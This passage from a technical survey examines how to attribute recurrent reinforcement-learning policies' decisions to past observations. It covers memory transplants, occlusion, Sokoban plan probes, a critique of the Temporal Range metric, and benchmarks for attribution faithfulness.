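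This recovery happened in rollouts, where the environment kept supplying the same information. A T-maze agent can't recover this way, because nothing in the corridor repeats the sign. A state that returned to the same values after every disturbance would also lose the information from the sign.

### Realistic replacements and matched episodes

One way to avoid the off-distribution problem is to replace the observation with a realistic one, but the whole sequence must also be realistic. If the corridor reading 101 replaces the sign in a T-maze, the agent has seen every observation before, but it has never been through an episode without a sign. Replacing the sign with the opposite one produces an ordinary episode, but tests only whether the sign's direction mattered.

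Matched episodes do the same for the hidden state. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, audited robot policies that store their history in explicit memory. In one task, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to that tray. They built pairs of histories, one for each tray, that ended in identical current input, including camera images and joint readings. They ran the policy once with each memory, using the same random numbers, and checked which tray each action approached.

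The action changed with the memory in every pair. But the robot chose the correct tray with both memories and under every random seed in only 20 of 64 pairs, although the same policy had succeeded in all 20 ordinary episodes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot can recover from a wrong decision by replanning, so a successful episode doesn't show that any particular decision was correct. In another task, swapping two blocks, all the actions changed with the memory, but both memories led to the same choice of tray.

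A change in the action is therefore not enough to show that the policy used the remembered content. The action must also change in the direction that the content implies. This is a reason to score a transplant by the logit difference between the two relevant actions rather than by the distance between two sets of logits.

Transplants also need a control. Zhang and colleagues included pairs in which the robot had picked up the block from the same tray but taken a different detour. The equivalent for a recurrent policy is to transplant a state from another episode with the same cue. If that also changes the turn, the disruption comes from the transplant itself, not the cue.

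Researchers can check what information survived an intervention by fitting a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from the hidden state. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies such probes to an LSTM policy that regains control of an aircraft after an interruption. A probe trained on uninterrupted episodes may do worse after an interruption because the state has lost the information or now encodes it differently. A second probe, fitted to the interrupted episodes, helps distinguish between these explanations.

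The remaining reply is to use several references. In the cue example, a weaker north cue ($s = 0.5$) lowers the output by 0.104, and the blank and south cues lower it further, so the original content supported north relative to all three. If the sign of the effect differs between reasonable references, there is no single removal effect to report, and each result should be given with its reference.

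### Occlusion and resets in trained agents

The best-known work of this kind on recurrent policies mostly concerns the current frame. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied game-playing agents with a 256-unit LSTM. Covering part of the screen with a grey square would add edges and colour that weren't there, so they blurred a small region instead:

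$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M) + A_t \odot M.$$

$I_t$ is the current frame, $A_t$ is a blurred copy of it, and $M$ is a soft-edged mask centred on the region. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without removing the ball. The region's score is half the squared distance between the logits before and after blurring.

Because all the earlier frames stay the same, each test takes a single policy step. The frames were 80 by 80 pixels, so a score every 5 pixels in each direction requires 256 tests per map. Mapping the previous 100 frames as well would take 25,600 partial replays.

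These maps can easily mislead someone interested in memory. As the Pong agent lined up its winning shot, its own paddle was salient and the ball was not. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball moves deterministically and so needs little attention. The LSTM may instead have already stored the ball's position and speed from earlier frames. Blurring only the current frame doesn't show which explanation is right. The score can also register changes that don't affect the policy. In a game with six actions, raising every logit by 1 gives a score of 3, although every action's probability stays the same.

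The method passed a test with a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with added pixels that revealed an expert's most likely action, and others on frames where those pixels were random. The two groups could not be told apart by their play, but their saliency maps clearly differed.

To study the role of memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. To a first approximation, this changes each logit by 1% of its gradient times activation for the cell state, so it measures local sensitivity rather than the effect of losing the memory. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball hit the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A random disturbance of the same size would have been a useful control.

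Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to mask as much of the last four frames as possible while keeping the agent's actions and value estimates close to the originals. The agents had a GRU, and the training data came from 10,000 stretches of play, each 64 steps long. Once trained, the network produces a mask in one pass, so the computation used to train it is spread over many decisions.

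They also hid parts of the frames during play and measured the return. Hiding parts of the current frame lowered the return more than hiding parts of any one earlier frame, which had little effect. Hiding parts of the last three frames, or of all four, nearly collapsed the return. Older frames may look less important than they are because the four-frame stacks overlap. A frame masked in the third position was visible in the fourth position one step earlier, so the GRU could have stored it then.

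When Shi and colleagues gave a recurrent agent only one frame at a time, it played badly and the masks fell almost entirely on the current frame. They conclude that recurrence alone isn't enough for these games. The masks may well be faithful to this particular agent, which never learned to use its memory.

The simplest reset test is in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers* (Lee, van Baar and colleagues, 2019), which studied a robot that tilts a circular maze to guide a marble to the centre. Lee, van Baar and colleagues multiplied each LSTM unit's activation by its weight for the chosen action and dropped the negative products. At each step, fewer than 10% of the units supplied half of the remaining total. Some of these units contributed only when the marble was in a particular ring or a small region of the maze.

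When the marble was near the centre, a unit's output gate could open more than 20 steps before the unit began to contribute. Farther out, the delay was 10 steps or less. Lee and colleagues suggest that the marble accelerates faster near the centre, so the policy needs more steps to slow it down before a turn. In another experiment, they never passed the previous hidden and cell states to the LSTM. The robot still moved the marble inwards but took longer to get it through the opening one ring from the centre. They regard the two findings as consistent and conclude that the policy uses its memory to choose better actions near the centre. They give no figures for the experiment without memory, and the delay between a gate and a contribution doesn't identify which observation mattered. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that the robot could make most of its moves without memory.

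### When an observation changes actions but not the return

An observation can change what an agent does without affecting how well it performs. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found this throughout their Atari agents. They compressed each hidden state and observation into a short code of discrete values and recorded which states followed which. This gave them a finite-state machine that imitated the recurrent policy. Most states had only one possible next state, but at a few, which they call decision points, the next state depended on the observation.

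They then took each decision point in turn, forced the machine to always take the most frequent branch, and ran the game again. If the return did not drop, they made the change permanent. In all seven Atari games, this removed every decision point without lowering the return. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820 with a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen.

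The Pong machine shows how such a decision point arises. It chose between three loops of play based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. A faithful attribution would highlight the ball, and a person would naturally conclude that the machine was tracking it, even though all three loops won the point.

A fixed sequence could work because the games were deterministic. In LunarLander, where the starting conditions vary, pruning one machine removed only 11 of its 195 decision points, so the observations mattered there. The pruning also applies to the extracted machine, which only approximates the network. On versions of Atari with randomness, Danesh and colleagues often couldn't extract a machine simple enough to analyse.

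This is why the sixth procedure compares both actions and return. If removing an observation changes the action but not the return over many seeds, the policy uses that observation but performs equally well without it.

### A plan in the hidden state

The most detailed work on altering a recurrent policy's state is on a policy that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The policy is a stack of three LSTM layers that keeps a vector for every square of the board and updates three times per move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box from there. The probes predicted at least 90% of the box moves 50 steps before they happened.

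A probe can find information that the policy doesn't use, so they also edited the state. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector for a direction and $h$ the state at a square, the smallest edit that raises the probe's output to a chosen value $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

After its hidden state was edited, the agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when all three alternative directions were tried and a success was counted if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. A probe for the agent's own future movements was also fairly accurate, but editing the state with it worked only 7.1% of the time.

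The failures occurred partly because the edits pushed the hidden state off-distribution. Strong edits made the agent act randomly. Editing one square also made the state inconsistent, because the plan for the other squares stayed the same. When the edits stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan.

In separate work, Bush, Chung and colleagues also found plans in a Sokoban agent of this type and steered the agent by changing those plans (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

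Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found that the plan is stored in identifiable channels of the hidden state, many of which represent a single direction of movement. They tested these channels with a gentler reset, setting a channel's previous value to zero and recomputing its activation from the previous observation. This removes what the channel had accumulated but keeps its value close to the values that occurred in training. Resetting the 59 plan channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The groups differ in size, but resetting a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

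### Computed, not stored

The network builds its Sokoban plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cutting back those that run into obstacles, so the plan isn't a record of anything the agent saw. When Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the same frame several times before letting it move, the plan became longer and more accurate, although the repeated frames added no new information. Six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%.

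No single past input explains a plan of this kind. Every frame shows the whole level, so occluding one frame should make little difference. But if a planned path crosses ten free squares within a frame and there is no way around, blocking any one of them ruins the plan, so the ten removal effects add up to ten times the effect of blocking all ten together. Both results would be faithful without describing the plan.

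Deleting a step from a recording removes both the observation and the computation the network does at that step. Replacing the frame with a copy of the previous one removes only the new information, so comparing the two shows whether the later action needed the observation or the computation. For example, the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, and its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the circles with the same number of repeated frames, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. The steps evidently mattered because they gave the network time to compute, and the content of the frames was mostly irrelevant.

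Besides planning, a policy can build a map in its state. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents without vision that reached their goal in about 95% of new environments. After one agent had found its way from a start to a goal, the experimenters transplanted its memory into a second agent, which then made the same trip without the first agent's detours. They also decoded a map of the free space from the memory. An attribution for one of the second agent's turns would spread over much of the first agent's walk, but the map would explain the turn more directly.

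## Measuring how far back a policy looks

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how many steps of history a policy uses, not a score for every past observation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues designed Temporal Range to give that number. They measured it on trained recurrent policies, so their results are more direct evidence about reinforcement learning than the text experiments are. However, the formula is flawed because it gives a score of about 8 to a policy that looks exactly one step back.

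### The formula

Take a window of $T$ observations. At each step $s$, the policy produces a vector of outputs $y_s$, such as its action logits. The Jacobian $J_{s,t} = \partial y_s / \partial x_t$ relates them to an earlier observation $x_t$ through the product of step-to-step Jacobians described earlier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reduce each matrix to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They average the norms over all later outputs and compute a weighted mean lag:

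$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \lVert J_{s,t} \rVert, \qquad \hat\rho_T = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_t}.$$

The weight $w_t$ is the average sensitivity of later outputs to the observation at step $t$, and $T-t$ is the number of steps from that observation to the end of the window.

The paper reports needing one backward pass per sequence. But each pass differentiates a single number, so 32 steps with two logits each take about 60 passes, which can run as a batch. For a policy that isn't differentiable, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest training a small substitute on the same task and measuring the substitute instead. It may use its memory quite differently from the original policy, as the differences between architectures below show.

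They justify the formula with axioms adapted from *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which measures how far apart interacting nodes in a graph are. Consider a linear map with one output at the end of the window, $L = \sum_t B_t x_t$. Its range should satisfy three rules:

1. If the output depends only on the observation $k$ steps before the end, through a matrix $B$, the range is $\lVert B \rVert k$.
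2. If two maps depend on different time steps, the range of their sum is the sum of their ranges.
3. Multiplying the map by $\alpha$ multiplies the range by $|\alpha|$.

If $L$ is split into one piece per time step, these rules allow only one formula, $\sum_t \lVert B_t \rVert (T-t)$. This total grows with both the number of interactions and their distance, so ten interactions at lag 1 count as much as one equally strong interaction at lag 10. Dividing by $\sum_t \lVert B_t \rVert$ gives an average lag instead.

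The proof covers only a single output at the last step. The axioms don't imply the average over later outputs, and that average violates the first axiom. With one output at the end, $w_t$ is $\lVert B \rVert / k$, so the unnormalized range is $\lVert B \rVert$ for every $k$.

### What a mean lag leaves out

A norm has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for an action from evidence against it. It also doesn't show which feature of the observation mattered or which action the observation favoured.

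The mean lag can also fall on an observation that the policy doesn't use. For example, a policy that is equally sensitive to the observations 1 and 21 steps back, and to no others, has a mean lag of 11. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe the range as an upper bound for choosing how much history to keep. In this example, however, a window of 12 observations would drop the one from 21 steps back, which the policy uses.

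Multiplying all the outputs or all the inputs by a constant doesn't change the mean lag, so changing the softmax temperature has no effect on it. Rescaling a single feature can change it, for example by expressing speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second.

### The measured ranges

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained policies for 10 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared policies whose memory was a GRU, an LSTM, LEM or LinOSS. LEM (Long Expressive Memory) is a recurrent network designed to keep gradients stable over long sequences, and LinOSS is a linear state-space model with oscillating dynamics.

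In CartPole, the agent observes nearly everything it needs. Stateless CartPole hides the positions, and a third version adds noise. In Repeat First, the agent must recall an early value later in the episode. In Copy-$k$, it must output the observation from $k$ steps ago, so the correct lag is known. The table gives each range in steps, with the policy's return, on a scale from 0 to 1, in brackets.

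| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 (0.99) | 1.9 (1.00) | 9.6 (0.96) | 12.4 (0.91) |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 (0.89) | 4.4 (1.00) | 13.7 (0.93) | 12.5 (0.80) |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 12.3 (0.53) | 9.8 (0.49) | 15.3 (0.41) | 14.2 (0.47) |
| Repeat First | 17.8 (0.54) | 3.7 (0.36) | 12.5 (1.00) | 21.2 (0.91) |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 (0.98) | 8.4 (0.98) | 12.3 (0.44) | 11.1 (0.85) |
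| Copy-3 | 12.1 (0.82) | 7.9 (0.95) | 17.3 (0.39) | 13.3 (0.46) |
| Copy-5 | 15.1 (0.46) | 10.5 (0.65) | 17.3 (0.33) | 14.7 (0.39) |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 (0.52) | 12.2 (0.47) | 15.9 (0.41) | 16.7 (0.51) |

Three of the four architectures score about 10 to 12 on CartPole, despite the abstract's claim that the range stays small in fully observed control. On Copy-1, where the correct range is 1, the scores run from 8.4 to 12.3. Poor training explains some of these high scores, since half of the 32 returns are below 0.55 and a policy that hasn't learned to copy can't be used to test the measure. But the GRU nearly solves Copy-1 and still scores 8.4.

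The ordering is more informative than the values. For LEM and LinOSS, the range rises steadily with $k$, but only by about 6 steps from Copy-1 to Copy-10, while $k$ rises by 9. For the GRU and LSTM, the range rises less consistently.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report the average error against $k$, which for the GRU falls from 7.4 on Copy-1 to 2.3 on Copy-10. The scores are already too high on Copy-1, so the error shrinks as $k$ rises towards them, and the GRU's return on Copy-10 is only 0.47. The smaller error therefore doesn't mean that the measure is more accurate.

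### Why a one-step copier scores 7.7

The definition itself accounts for much of the excess. The following calculation isn't in the paper. Suppose a policy solves Copy-$k$ perfectly, so $y_s = U x_{s-k}$ at every step. The observation at step $t$ then affects one later output, at step $t+k$. Averaging over all $T-t$ later outputs gives $w_t = \lVert U \rVert/(T-t)$, and multiplying by the lag gives $\lVert U \rVert$ for every observation up to step $T-k$. Therefore

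$$\hat\rho_T = \frac{T-k}{\sum_{\ell=k}^{T-1} 1/\ell} = \frac{T-k}{H_{T-1}-H_{k-1}},$$

where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1n$ and $H_0 = 0$. The paper's settings list a Jacobian window of 32 steps. With $T = 32$ and $k = 1$, the score is $31/4.03 = 7.7$. The same policy would score 13.3 with a window of 64 and 23.4 with a window of 128.

The formula counts every lag to the end of the window rather than to the output that the observation affects. An observation at step 5 that affects only the output at step 6 therefore gets a lag of 27 instead of 1. The paper's derivation for Copy-$k$ gives exactly $k$ because it sets every output before the last one to zero, so the only remaining output is at the end of the window. The experiments, however, use the outputs at every step.

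In an appendix to the paper, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replace the average over later outputs with the maximum, which lets us check this explanation. A perfect copier would then give the same weight to every observation it copies and score $(T-1+k)/2$.

| Task | Average: perfect copier | Average: measured | Maximum: perfect copier | Maximum: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 7.7 | 8.4 to 12.3 | 16.0 | 15.5 to 16.0 |
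| Copy-3 | 11.5 | 7.9 to 17.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 to 18.9 |
| Copy-5 | 13.9 | 10.5 to 17.3 | 18.0 | 15.8 to 18.8 |
| Copy-10 | 18.4 | 12.2 to 16.7 | 20.5 | 17.4 to 18.1 |

The maximum version gives values within about half a step of 16 for all four Copy-1 policies, as predicted. It would also give 16 for any policy whose sensitivity depends only on the lag and is greatest at lag 1. The four policies on ordinary CartPole score between 16.0 and 16.4. The way the formula counts lags is enough to produce this clustering, though Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute it to the largest Jacobian norms being similar across tasks.

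The CartPole scores also become less surprising. If a policy's sensitivity shrinks by a third with each further step into the past, its mean lag is 3, excluding the current observation. Temporal Range gives this policy a score of 9.9, the same as LEM's score on CartPole. The paper treats such scores as evidence that LEM and the LSTM use a longer history on this task, but a policy with a fairly short memory would get the same score.

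This doesn't explain every result. If sensitivity depends only on the lag, the score can't fall below 7.7, yet the GRU scores below 5 on three tasks. The score could be lower if the policy were much more sensitive near the end of the window. But when the maximum is used instead of the average, the GRU scores 16.1 to 16.9 on those tasks, which suggests that its largest sensitivities are spread over the whole window. If they are spread evenly, the score using the average can't fall below about 6. The two sets of scores may come from different runs, or the code may differ from the published formula.

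### Counting the lag to each output

The remedy is to measure each lag from the observation to the output it affects. First, average the norms at each lag $j$, then take the mean:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{T-j}\sum_{s=j+1}^{T}\lVert J_{s,s-j}\rVert, \qquad \text{mean lag} = \frac{\sum_j j\,g_j}{\sum_j g_j}.$$

A perfect copier now scores exactly $k$ for any window long enough to contain the lag. The sum can also start at $j=0$ to include the current observation. Temporal Range leaves that observation out, so it gives the same score to a policy that barely uses its memory and one that depends on its memory, if both spread their sensitivity over the past in the same way.

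| How sensitivity depends on lag | Temporal Range, $T=32$ | Mean lag, past only | Mean lag, with current observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only lag 1 | 7.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Halves at each step back | 9.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shrinks by a third at each step back | 9.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal at every lag | 16.0 | 16 | 15.5 |
| Only lag 10 | 18.4 | 10 | 10 |

Temporal Range ranks the last two rows in the wrong order, so the flaw can affect comparisons between policies as well as the values.

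*DeciMamba* (2024) already measures how much context Mamba uses by counting lags back from each output. It computes the average distance of the implicit attention weights from the main diagonal of the attention matrix, where each output is paired with the input at the same step. This distance grows with context length, so *DeciMamba* also divides it by that length to estimate the proportion of the context in use.

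POPGym Arcade (Wang et al.) avoids the problem by explaining only one output near the end of each episode. It divides the gradient norm for each observation by the episode's total, then averages these profiles over many episodes to get the recall density. With all seven memory architectures, the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial share of recall density, even in the fully observed games described earlier. PPO policies showed the same pattern. The networks could have ignored the memory, because a connection bypassed it.

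The CartPole policies in the Temporal Range study may therefore use old observations too, though their scores don't establish this. Recall density measures time as a fraction of the episode, so its averaged profile doesn't give a lag in steps. For example, the midpoint is 10 steps back in a 20-step episode and 100 steps back in a 200-step one.

### Window ablations

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested how much history the policies needed to perform well. They used a window ablation, in which they rebuilt the hidden state at every step from the last $m$ observations and measured the return, for $m = 1, 2, 4, \dots, 64$. The table shows the window with the highest return, followed by that return in brackets. For Copy-$k$, it also shows the smallest tested window that contains the observation to be copied.

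| Task | Smallest sufficient window | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | – | 4 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | 64 (1.00) |
| Stateless CartPole | – | 8 (0.83) | 8 (0.96) | 16 (0.50) | 16 (1.00) |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | – | 16 (0.81) | 16 (1.00) | 16 (0.77) | 8 (0.66) |
| Repeat First | – | 1 (1.00) | 8 (0.68) | 16 (0.72) | 16 (0.94) |
| Copy-1 | 2 | 4 (0.99) | 2 (1.00) | 2 (0.65) | 4 (0.75) |
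| Copy-3 | 4 | 16 (0.61) | 8 (1.00) | 4 (0.55) | 4 (0.23) |
| Copy-5 | 8 | 8 (0.66) | 8 (1.00) | 8 (0.44) | 8 (0.38) |
| Copy-10 | 16 | 16 (0.87) | 16 (0.23) | 16 (0.90) | 16 (1.00) |

The ablations recover the true lag much better than Temporal Range does. In 12 of the 16 Copy cases, the best window is the smallest one that could work, and in the other four it is larger. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that performance recovers at a window of about the range plus one, but rounding this sum up to the next tested window predicts the best window in only 2 of the 16 cases. They attribute cases where the range falls short of the best window to the gaps between tested windows, but in most of the Copy cases the range is too long.

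Their remark that cutting the history to one observation hurts performance does not hold for CartPole. The GRU did equally well with every window, and the LSTM, despite its range of 9.6, did best with a window of 1.

The best-performing window can be longer than the shortest adequate one. LinOSS performed best on CartPole with a window of 64, but shorter windows might have done nearly as well. LEM's result on Repeat First can't reflect recall, because a window of one observation no longer contains the early value when the agent needs it.

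### When a short window beats the full history

In a further test, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured Temporal Range on small LEM policies and used it to choose window lengths for larger ones. Each length was the range plus one, rounded up. They also tried windows half as long.

| Task | Range | Full history | Window from the range | Half window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 12.3 | 0.47 | 0.95 (14 observations) | 0.64 (7 observations) |
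| Copy-3 | 12.1 | 0.93 | 0.97 (14 observations) | 0.84 (7 observations) |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 | 0.56 | 0.98 (18 observations) | 0.05 (9 observations) |

The paper concludes that Temporal Range identifies sufficient context. It did in these experiments, but the Copy results follow from how many observations each task requires. Copy-10 requires 11, so a window of 18 is long enough and a window of 9 is too short. Copy-3 requires 4, so a window of 14 is more than three times as long as necessary, and even half that window does fairly well.

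On Noisy Stateless CartPole, the return with the window was 201% of the return with the full history. The full history contains everything in the window, so either the policy handled the full history badly or the two evaluations differed in some other way. Wang and colleagues' noise experiments suggest one way the full history could lower the return, since a corrupted observation could still change a CartPole agent's action 50 or even 100 steps later. A 14-observation window would have dropped that observation long before then.

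The policy may also perform better with states like those early in an episode, which rebuilt states resemble. Third, the baseline, which the paper describes as final training performance, may include random exploration that the windowed evaluation doesn't. The paper doesn't test any of these explanations.

The practical benefit is also doubtful for recurrent policies, because they normally need only one update per action, while rebuilding the hidden state from 18 observations takes 18 updates.

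### A procedure

1. Compute the Jacobian norms and plot $g_j$ against the lag, including lag 0, before calculating a mean. Plot several episodes separately, since an average can blur peaks that move. To explain a single decision, use only the output at that step.
2. Run the code on a hand-written copier, which needs no training. The profile should have one spike at $k$. Then train the same architecture on Copy-$k$, and use the result for calibration only if the policy solves the task.
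3. Double the window. If the mean lag rises noticeably, the first window was too short to capture all the dependence.
4. Run a window ablation, testing every $m$ around the peaks and the end of the profile's tail. Report the smallest window that comes within a chosen margin of the full-history return, and select actions the same way in both conditions.
5. If the profile is long but a short window is enough, the policy is sensitive to old observations that it doesn't need for its return. If the profile is short but the policy needs a long window, replace the old observations directly. The gradient may be saturated, or the rebuilt states may be too unlike those in training.

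In a T-maze with the sign 50 steps before the junction, the profile for the turn should peak at lag 50, and the return should drop once the window is shorter than 51 observations.

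## Testing an attribution and comparing methods

A plausible heatmap, such as one that highlights the sign in a T-maze, doesn't by itself show that the policy used the sign. The six tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and an attribution that fails an early one is rarely worth pursuing.

| Test | What a failure suggests | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | A bug, or relevance lost to biases or a stabiliser | That the right inputs got the credit |
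| Task with a known answer | The method fails even on a simple problem | That it works on a large trained policy |
| Randomised weights | The heatmap reflects the architecture, not what the network learned | That the heatmap is accurate |
| Deletion and insertion | The ranking misses inputs that matter | That the network handles altered inputs normally |
| Second training seed | The explanation may hold for one network only | That either heatmap is faithful |
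| Actions and return | The highlighted inputs don't affect behaviour | Which route the effect took |

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) should give scores that add up to a known total, which can be checked with a single subtraction. Occlusion and plain gradients have no such total. Passing this conservation check is only weak evidence that the scores are correct. All four LRP product rules aim to conserve relevance, yet in the arithmetic test below, the correlation between their scores and the correct answers ranges from about 0 to almost 1.

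### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell on two tasks where the correct attribution is known. Each time step has two channels. At two randomly chosen steps, the first channel holds a relevant number and the second holds 0. At every other step, the first channel holds 0 and the second holds an irrelevant number. In one task, the network must output the sum of the two relevant numbers. In the other, it must output the first relevant number minus the second.

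They trained 50 networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 13 or 14 steps. All the networks solved their task almost exactly. A correct attribution gives each number its own value (with the sign reversed for the number subtracted) and every other step zero. The correlations should therefore both be 1 on addition, and 1 and -1 on subtraction.

| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share on the two numbers |
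|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.98, -0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, -0.69 | 25% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, -0.99 | 99% |
| LRP, half | 0.29, 0.51 | 54% | 0.08, -0.29 | 42% |
| LRP, absolute | 0.07, 0.12 | 18% | 0.01, -0.23 | 15% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 18% | 0.03, -0.08 | 15% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | -0.26, -0.50 | 49% |

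Four methods succeed on addition, which doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. Subtraction requires the network to remember which number came first, and only gradient times input and signal-take-all still succeed. The proportional and absolute rules do very badly, putting about 15% of the scores on the two numbers, which is about what spreading the scores evenly over 13 or 14 steps would do.

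Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails on subtraction because saturated gates make its linear approximation inaccurate. They say occlusion fails because it removes one of the two numbers that the network always saw in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion assigned about 75% of its total attribution to steps whose removal left both numbers in place. Every training step contains one nonzero number, so a step of zeros is new to the network wherever it occurs. It would have been fairer to replace each removed step with a different number for the network to ignore.

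The task is a poor test of how a method treats gates. In the usual adding problem, markers show which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues left the markers out because it isn't clear how much relevance a marker should get, but this also removed the kind of input that signal-take-all ignores. The correct answer is also linear, so no input can matter only by determining whether another one counts, and a number's gradient times its value, its removal effect and its Shapley value are all the same. Arras and colleagues describe the task as a necessary but not sufficient check.

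### Planted words

A harder test needs an input that counts only in the presence of another. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in real texts and let those words determine the label. They used three rules:

1. A single word determines the label.
2. A word determines the label only if a particular context word also appears.
3. Two words determine the label by their order.

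They also checked that the networks had learned the rules. Networks trained with the planted words scored at least 99.7% on texts where only those words predicted the label, and networks trained without them scored 50%.

They measured the share of the planted words that each method ranked at the top. The table shows the results on long film reviews for an LSTM and for BERT, a transformer. Integrated gradients used a reference of zero.

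| Rule | LSTM: gradient times input | LSTM: gradient size | LSTM: integrated gradients | BERT: gradient times input | BERT: gradient size | BERT: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Word with context | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Ordered pair | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

On the LSTM, gradient times input identifies the planted word perfectly when the rule depends on a single word, but finds about a third of the planted words when the rule depends on context. The context word has the same role as the light that shows whether a sign is genuine. Bastings and colleagues didn't test relevance propagation, so we don't know whether its signal-take-all rule would miss the context word. Testing this would be easy and more informative than adding another linear task.

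The table also shows that a method's performance can depend on the architecture. Gradient size is the best of the three on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only about half of the planted words when there are two. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. They trained one network for each combination of architecture, dataset and rule, so small differences may not be reliable.

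### Mixed documents and verbs

Poerner and colleagues built two tests that need no artificial words. In the first, they shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them ten at a time and classified the result. A method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a document of the predicted class. In the second, a network predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a method scores a hit if its top-ranked word is the verb's subject. The table gives the share of hits for LSTMs. The subject column covers only correct predictions.

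| Method | Business reviews | Newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |

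Signal-take-all is at or near the top in every column and did about as well on GRUs. Gradient size does worse than always choosing the last word before the verb. For a recurrent policy, the equivalent baseline is always choosing the most recent observations, and an attribution method should at least beat it.

How well occlusion works depends heavily on the window size. Removing seven words at a time works well on reviews, where several words usually support the same opinion, but badly when a single word matters. The cue a policy responds to may last one step or twenty, so several window sizes are worth trying.

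Poerner and colleagues also tested cases where the LSTM predicted the wrong form of the verb. Signal-take-all's top word was a noun matching the predicted form in 52% of these cases, compared with 91% when the LSTM was right. Other words can also indicate number, so the attribution may be faithful in some of the remaining cases. Still, developers mostly want explanations of mistakes, and a method's results on correct decisions may overstate how well it explains incorrect ones.

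In all these tests, knowing which inputs the task requires is useful only if the network solved the task in the expected way. In the fully observable games of Wang and colleagues, only the current frame matters, but their agents still responded to old frames. A researcher who judged attributions by what the task requires would have rejected gradients that described those agents correctly.

### Randomised weights

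In this test, a researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the attribution for the same input. If the attribution barely changes, it can't reflect anything the network learned.

The test is especially useful for recurrent policies because even an untrained recurrent network can produce a heatmap that fades for older observations. With small random weights, an LSTM's forget gates are about half open, so the gradient along the cell state roughly halves with each step into the past. If a trained policy's heatmap fades at the same rate, the fading isn't evidence that the policy learned to rely on recent observations.

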